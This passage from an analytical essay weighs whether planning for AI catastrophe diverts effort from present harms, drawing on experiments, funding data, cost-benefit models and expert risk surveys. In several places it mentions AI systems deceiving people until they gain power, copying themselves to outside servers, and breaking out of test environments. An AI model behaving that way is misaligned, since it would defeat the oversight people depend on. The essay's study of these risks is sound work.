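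| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven results for immediate harm went up, but only one rise was statistically significant. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

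The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A plausible explanation is that biased software may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third experiment, which was larger and partly designed as a replication, found a slight rise. The fall is a reason to repeat the test, particularly in Britain, since only the second experiment recruited people there.

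The ratings of capability are also harder to interpret than the others. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each.

The experiments provide good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about present harms. They cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. They also let participants raise every rating at once, whereas money or working time spent on one problem is not available for another. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, but a government could cut its spending on algorithmic bias, or a company could move its engineers to other work, without any change in public concern. Hoes made a more careful claim than the paper's title when she told the University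 of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Another test, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States were shown 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. The aim was to learn which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

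Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last overall and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Some message has to come last in a ranking, even if all of them work, and the researchers did not test whether one worry displaces another. Still, a subject that moves people so little seems unlikely to make them forget about jobs and children. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 per cent of the public were concerned about loss of control, about the same share as were concerned about jobs. Many people apparently share the fear without being inclined to act on it.

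Trippenbach and colleagues say they worry about extinction, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the extreme risks. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of extinction will bring present harms more publicity. Present harms may then distract from catastrophic ones, because a law that protects children from chatbots may do very little about loss of control.

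### What lawmakers and funders did

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a December 2023 review by Erich Grunewald for evidence about institutions. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He looked at five strands of evidence and considered each one weak by itself.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gave this less weight because international summits tend to take up global problems and leave local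 ones to national governments. Biden's order was better evidence of what one government would do with its own powers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Grunewald also analysed Google searches from January 2022 onwards. In his statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with falls of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about AI and copyright and 0.1 in searches on the topic "AI ethics", and with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model left out other influences on searches, as Grunewald acknowledged, so it cannot show that interest in one topic caused the change in another.

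Campaigners against present harms did not seem to lose their audience either. Their Twitter followings grew at least as fast during the wave of coverage of extinction risk as before it, and at least three of them had a sudden jump in followers.

Funding is more informative, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations may take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions could reflect priorities from before the extinction statement.

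The last part of the argument was a comparison with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald was not convinced, because he thought few environmentalists care only about the near term, and that those who do sometimes complain that climate change gets all the attention.

By the end, Grunewald no longer thought the dispute over distraction was important. He expected it to last only as long as the two camps disagreed about how large the risks were.

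Narayanan, who co-wrote the comparison with firefighters, later said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He said their study was about individual opinion, which is a separate question from whether campaigners on one issue lose influence over policy to campaigners on the other. He did not think that had happened either, and he cited Biden's order as a case where each side had benefited from the other's efforts.

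*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the objection contested and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It says Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

In 2023 and 2024, governments acted on present harms while also discussing catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction argument, in which one concern shuts out the other. It is compatible with a weaker version, because interest in AI was growing very quickly. Work on present harms could have increased, but by less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

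### What evidence would settle it

Testing the claim about the public requires an experiment in which people must choose between causes. Researchers could give participants money to divide among charities that work on present harms from AI, charities that work on extreme risks, and charities unconnected with AI. Half the participants would first read about extinction over several weeks. If they then gave less than the other half to the charities working on present harms, the critics would be right about the public. If they instead gave less only to the charities unconnected with AI, talk of extinction would be drawing attention away from other causes, but not from the harms that most of these critics have in mind.

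To test the objection for lawmakers, researchers could count hearings, bills and regulators' staff in many countries before and after attention to extinction risk rose. They would have to include failed bills, which also take up time. If work on bias or privacy fell in the legislatures that debated extinction most, with no similar fall elsewhere, that would support the critics. If work on extinction and work on present harms rose in the same places, that would count against them, although a general surge of interest in AI could also produce that pattern.

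The claim about companies depends on their intentions and on how they were regulated. Lobbying records could show whether companies that warn of extinction in public also oppose rules on present harms in private, and internal documents might show whether they saw a connection between the two. It would also help to know whether those companies ended up with lighter regulation than companies whose leaders dismissed the danger. Proof of a deliberate strategy would be a good reason to distrust the companies' proposals, but it would not show how dangerous AI is.

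Engineers' time is the easiest to check, because many companies already record it. A manager can see whether the people who wrote the shutdown procedure came from the team that tests for bias, and whether anyone took over the work they left.

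## The objection that the effort is better spent elsewhere or later

An engineer who spends an hour on a shutdown procedure can't spend that hour testing a hiring tool for bias, even if public attention never shifts. People who make this opportunity-cost argument can accept that the danger is real and still prefer to do other work first, or to wait.

Blake Richards and three co-authors make this argument in their Noema essay, as well as the one about distraction, because money and researchers' time are limited too. They accept that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but consider it very unlikely. They want some research on the risk to continue and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

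### The surer return on present harms

Researchers have documented how facial recognition can restrict people's freedom, and others have proposed remedies. People who work on a known harm can also find out whether they are succeeding. For example, a team that repairs a biased hiring tool can test it again the following week, while a team that plans for loss of control may never learn whether its plan would have worked, and could spend years improving a bad one.

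A sure return can still be small, though. The easy gains usually come first, so an extra hour achieves less on a problem that many people already work on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, argues that catastrophic misalignment is the neglected problem. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The group has an interest in that conclusion, and researchers may be avoiding misalignment because they see no way to make progress on it. But if progress is possible, the ratio is a reason to expect an extra hour to achieve more on misalignment than on bias.

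### Plans that go out of date

Richards and his co-authors think people should forecast AI's near future and discuss its likely harms. But they argue that the unknowns further ahead multiply so fast that planning around a forecast becomes impractical. For example, a list of log entries for detecting whether a model has copied itself may be useless after the next release.

Other parts of a plan, such as a decision about who may shut a system down, offline backups and regular drills, could stay useful through many changes of model. The objection is therefore much stronger against detailed scenarios for systems nobody has built than against these basic preparations.

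Waiting lets engineers learn more before they act, but this helps only if they learn it early enough to use it. Suppose a safeguard takes eighteen months to build, and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months. That length will double five times before the safeguard is finished. Anyone who wants the safeguard ready for agents that can do a month's work therefore has to start when agents can do about five hours' work.

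The AI Futures Project lists problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled, including antibiotic resistance, the cost of housing in big cities and the slow growth of nuclear power. A full return to nuclear power could take decades even if governments started today. But these examples are chosen in hindsight, and people forget the neglected problems that never became serious. It was also fairly clear how to act early on these problems, for example by prescribing fewer antibiotics, whereas nobody knows which technical method would keep a much more capable AI under control. An early start is still justified for things that are slow to build and useful in many possible futures, such as a staff of trained inspectors.

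### Waiting for checkpoints

Another reason to wait is that people may get clear warnings. Richards and his co-authors consider three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they could do without humanity only if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centre construction were all automated. They could hunt people only if they controlled weapons of mass destruction. They could damage the climate enough to cause extinction only by using vastly more energy, and people would have to build the data centres. Richards and his co-authors call these steps natural checkpoints, at which people would see the danger becoming more realistic and could intervene. They add that robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

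These checkpoints are steps toward extinction, and a catastrophe could happen well before them. The essay itself warns that a flawed AI system connected to nuclear weapons might kill millions without being superintelligent. An attack on a country's payment systems would not require robots.

A checkpoint is also useless unless a contingency plan lists it as a signal to act, so the argument for waiting supports planning and counts only against taking the most expensive measures now. Choosing the signals is difficult because large changes can happen in small steps. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025. None of those contracts has to involve giving an AI control of a weapon, and there may never be an obvious day to raise the alarm.

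People might also notice a checkpoint and carry on anyway. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026). The economist Charles Jones described the same problem in an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). Each laboratory reasons that it would not prevent a disaster by slowing down while the others continued, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing. A company that means to stop at a checkpoint therefore needs its competitors to stop too. Reaching such an agreement would take time, so negotiations would have to begin before anyone reached the checkpoint.

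### General resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. A deceptive system might avoid this by behaving well until it had power, but they regard deception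 as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because if many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

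Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, applies this to particular dangers. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions give governments little time. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic biology materials and to help hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software. Screening would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI.

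Much of this is itself planning for catastrophe, since someone has to set up the screening and early warnings before an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor object to plans built around one speculative scenario. The AI Futures Project shares enough of their policies to call them about 75 per cent allies, but it disputes the idea of a speculative risk. Nuclear war also depends on facts that nobody knows, and forecasters disagree about it too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The group adds that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

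The asteroid example supports the group on this point. Astronomers kept measuring instead of dismissing the 2 per cent chance as speculative. They could do this because somebody had already paid for the telescopes. Richards and his co-authors also mention asteroids, as a danger on which people sensibly spend little, but even a small budget can pay for monitoring.

Resilience works only if society survives the shock and its defenders can trust their tools. The AI Futures Project points out that a defender whose own AI is misaligned has no defence. Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor blame this partly on the need for many agencies and legislators to work together, which the US government does badly. An engineer who drops a specific plan because general resilience would be better may end up with neither.

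### What safety might be worth

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Jones thinks standard cost-benefit analysis can help (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, 2025). US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so they would spend up to $100 to spare one person a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. At the same rate, sparing someone a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. If the danger were twenty years away, spending that sum would take about 5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) each year. Jones counts only people who are already alive. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

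The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and spending may not achieve that. Jones therefore adds a formula for the risk that remains after people spend an amount *x*:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α describes how quickly spending removes that share. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5 per cent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Each dollar removes slightly less risk than the one before. People should keep spending on safety until one more dollar would do them as much good in consumption.

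If even the first dollar would do more good in consumption, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Jones calculates WTP for a 40-year-old who expects to live another forty years. In ten years' time, the rest of that person's life will be worth about 120 times a year's consumption, so removing a risk of half of 1 per cent is worth 0.6. The baseline product is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and Jones's best spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. If the starting risk were only 0.1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero, as it would be if money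 were one-fifth as effective.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, and ξ from 0 to 99 per cent. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrived from 5 to 20 years. One variation gave weight to a future population the size of today's, and another allowed a starting risk of up to 10 per cent.

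| Simulation | Average best share of GDP | Zero was best | At least 1% was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
| Future population counted | 18.4% | 15.0% of runs | 84.2% of runs |
| Starting risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% of runs | 86.5% of runs |

These results are hard to accept as they stand. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and in Jones's baseline it would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because the model values life in years of consumption but includes only one year's cost for ten years of spending. If the cost covers all ten years, *T* drops out of the condition for zero spending, the baseline product falls to 0.3, and the best level of spending becomes zero. Any spending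 would then require a starting risk of roughly 3 per cent, and zero would be the best choice in far more than a third of the simulations.

Spending may still be justified. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and either would be high enough. The formula also does not account for cheap first steps. In the baseline, the first $1 billion would remove only about 1/90,000 of the total risk. Deciding who may shut down a dangerous system costs very little and might remove far more.

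The first step of Jones's argument is sound and gives a simpler test. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans, so a $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it removed 1/34,000 of that risk. The dispute over opportunity cost then depends on whether safety work is that effective, which nobody has measured.

### What people spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Their donations add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, and more than half of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. The list includes some money twice because funders give to one another, and it leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety work.

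Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones described a third of that share, about $100 billion, as "straightforward to justify". The philanthropic total for 2026 is less than 2 per cent of the smaller figure. The problem with the units makes both targets unreliable guides. But $1.8 billion would be worth spending if it removed even one part in 19,000 of a 1 per cent risk.

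AI companies have far more to spend than philanthropies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. A tenth of that would be almost three times the philanthropic total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. Yet Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

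A company could plan for catastrophe by serving its customers a little less or making its models more powerful a little more slowly, although critics of planning tend to assume that the effort would come from work on present harms. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. In one case, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that to 51 per cent. In a milder case, the chance falls from 25 to 14 per cent. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by no more than about one percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they are illustrations,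 not forecasts. In the model, the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers, so the laboratory does not have to cut work on present harms, such as testing for bias.

### Dividing a thousand hours

Many teams cannot draw on a company's whole budget and have to divide the hours they are given. Suppose a team maintains AI software that controls drug pumps in hospitals across a country, and has 1,000 hours to spare this year. A known defect gives some patients the wrong dose and kills four people a year. The first 500 hours of repairs would save three of those four lives a year. The next 500 would go to rarer, harder cases and save another 0.2 lives a year on average.

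There is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty update will send wrong doses to every pump at once and kill 2,000 people, an expected loss of two lives a year. The team could spend 500 hours building a way to halt all the pumps and running drills in which nurses take over by hand. That would halve the deaths, saving an average of one life a year. Another 500 hours would save a further 0.3 lives a year.

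| Hours on the defect | Hours on the plan | Lives saved per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

An even split is the best of the three for any yearly chance of the faulty update between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100, because the first hours on each problem achieve much more than the later ones. The team therefore does not need a precise estimate of that chance.

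The answer is most likely to change if the plan works less well than assumed. The team can test its repairs, but it may not find out whether the plan works until the disaster happens. If the nurses never practise, or if the team has prepared for the wrong failure, the plan might prevent only 5 per cent of the deaths. It would then save 0.1 lives a year, and the team should spend all 1,000 hours on the defect.

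### Precautions that serve both purposes

Some precautions reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, so they take little effort away from present problems. If hospitals report every wrong dose, the team learns where the known defect does the most damage, and may also spot a fault that could affect every pump. To help the team spot such a fault, hospitals have to report near misses as well as injuries, because a fault that could kill thousands may not hurt anyone at first.

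Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project agree on little else, but both recommend incident reporting. The US government's Super Intelligence Force also asked for incident reporting mechanisms at its first meeting in October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Richards and his co-authors favour research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems because it would be useful immediately.

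Other measures help with one danger and may worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to release more models openly, to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting open release, on the other hand, could protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. A drill for responding to an AI agent that has copied itself to servers abroad doesn't worsen other dangers, but it also doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, so only the catastrophe it prepares for can justify the time it takes.

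## The view that the risk is too high for planning alone

Some people who build AI deny that catastrophe is unlikely. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

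Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

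The two men agreed about the danger but acted differently. Coxon left the industry. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as writing that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Hubinger kept his job and did not call for a halt in his reply. Their roles may partly explain the difference, since losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon slightly reduces a company's ability to make models more powerful, while losing a safety researcher like Hubinger reduces its ability to make them safe.

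Other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", so he probably described his colleagues' fears fairly. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the fears are justified. Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, and Hubinger's figure was a judgment rather than a measurement.

### The comparison with an aircraft

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* soon made a comparison with aircraft, which neither man had mentioned in these statements. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. No competent engineer would approve such an aircraft. Aviation and nuclear regulators' numerical targets for the worst failures are far stricter than one in ten.

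The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, not one flight, and is equivalent to a constant risk of just over 1 per cent a year. Engineers can also base an aircraft's failure rate on tests and flight records, whereas a 10 per cent estimate inside an AI laboratory may, as Axios points out, be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. However, the comparison is too favourable to AI developers on consent, because passengers choose to board an aircraft and most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk.

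Uncertainty about the risk doesn't help the developer much either. A manufacturer that had no idea how often its aircraft would crash would not get permission to carry passengers, because it has to show the regulator that they are safe. The comparison therefore works without an exact figure, but it does require some good reason to think the danger is real, since anyone could invent a 10 per cent chance of disaster for any new product.

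If Hubinger is roughly right, ordinary planning is inadequate. A plan that halved a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be a great achievement but would still leave a 5 per cent risk. To reduce the risk to one in a million, developers would have to remove 99.999 per cent of it.

### How many experts share the premise

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers on the probability of extinction. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues responded. Most received one of three questions about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

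Although nearly half the field seems to agree with Hubinger, many of them may have had a much later catastrophe in mind. None of the questions was about the next ten years in particular, and the respondents as a group gave machines only an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The answers also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Overall, 68 per cent of respondents considered good outcomes from such machines more likely than bad ones.

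A more recent study covers a shorter period and a milder kind of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments took no additional precautions, then assuming they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

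The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | No additional precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold, because $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at the $10 million that US agencies assign to a life. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold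 at about 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

The Delphi results provide little evidence about extinction, but they support the claim that planning may not be enough. The experts expected sensible precautions to remove roughly half of the largest risks, leaving a probability of catastrophe that most safety regulators would refuse to accept. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, so the experts may have imagined very different measures. They also didn't ask the experts which measures would work, or what a halt to development would achieve.

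The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and for nearly all the risks they rated developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies highest. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action by developers will suffice, because a company that slows down takes the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit. Competition may also lead developers to press for weaker regulation, so that both of the most responsible groups fail together.

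Experts may disagree so much partly because they picture AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their views on safety and their knowledge of its main ideas. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the result as two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe.

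This could mean that people become worried when they learn the arguments. It could equally mean that people who are already worried read about safety, while those who find the idea far-fetched don't. Field's result is a reason to ask sceptical experts which arguments they have considered, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Main worries and probabilities

A survey from University College London seems to count against this view. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Only 3.4 per cent of answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

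Some related worries appear under other headings. Another 4.0 per cent of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0 per cent about advanced AI and 1.0 per cent about human disempowerment. Even if no answer was counted twice, the total would be only 10.4 per cent.

These results do not contradict those of Grace and colleagues, because a person's greatest worry need not be the outcome with the largest expected loss, and people asked only for their greatest worry cannot report their second. Suppose that 100 researchers each believe AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and is certain to flood elections with false information. All of them might name misinformation as their main worry. The share naming extinction would then be zero, although the median probability they gave it would be 10 per cent. If instead three of the researchers were almost sure of extinction and the other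 97 thought it impossible, the share naming extinction would be 3 per cent, but the median probability would be zero.

The same people can also give both kinds of answer. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern various developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, although the respondents as a group assigned a sizeable probability to extinction. In the Delphi study, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

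Still, the London survey is some evidence against the idea that most AI researchers privately agree with Hubinger. A person who expected a greater than one-in-ten chance of everyone dying within a decade would probably name it as the main worry, and few respondents did in 2024. But more than three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organisations, and all of them answered two years before AI models broke out of companies' test environments and into real computer systems. Staff at the leading companies in late 2026 might answer differently.

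### Whether to trust the estimates

Grace's survey has attracted the most criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully.

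Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers to forecast the future at all, because they think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain those researchers are.

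Dietterich's complaint about the assumption does not apply to the survey's separate questions about extinction, which did not tell respondents to assume that the machines would exist. Grace and colleagues made that assumption in a general question about the machines' long-run effects, where the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent. The answers to the extinction questions were as high or higher. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates and that seniority made little difference to the answers. About one in seven of those invited took part, so those who did not could still hold different views.

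Other signs suggest that the wording of the question affects the answers. One group of respondents estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and 47 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more, although one way of reaching an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if a vivid cause made the outcome easier to believe.

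The Delphi study has a similar weakness, because people asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box, including the one marked "catastrophic". The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which is hard to believe for such a varied list. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

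Forecasters with a record of accurate predictions give much lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which 88 of these "superforecasters" gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known, usually within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to an event that has never happened.

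Individual estimates of "p(doom)", researchers' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* puts Roman Yampolskiy's at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent according to Axios but about 50 per cent according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

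All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) confirms that forecasters have no standard method for producing them. It is also hard to judge the forecasts by what happens. If AI causes no catastrophe in the next ten years, a forecaster who said 1 per cent and another who said 10 per cent can both claim they were right.

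Katja Grace thinks it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, even though her paper warns that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. Policymakers can use those predictions as a reason to investigate the risk without treating them as measurements of it. Dietterich called for research that would carefully assess each risk and benefit.

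Another reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk. A government that allows companies to build superintelligence implicitly judges the danger acceptable, and that judgment is no better supported than Hubinger's. Some decisions also need only a rough figure. Engineers would reject an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of disaster as firmly as one with a 10 per cent chance, so they could act on an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten.

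The surveys are good evidence that many people who understand AI take extinction seriously, but they do not establish that the chance of it is more than 10 per cent within a decade. The premise that the risk is too high for planning alone is therefore plausible but unproven, and how much proof it needs depends on what would be lost by holding back.

### The case for holding back

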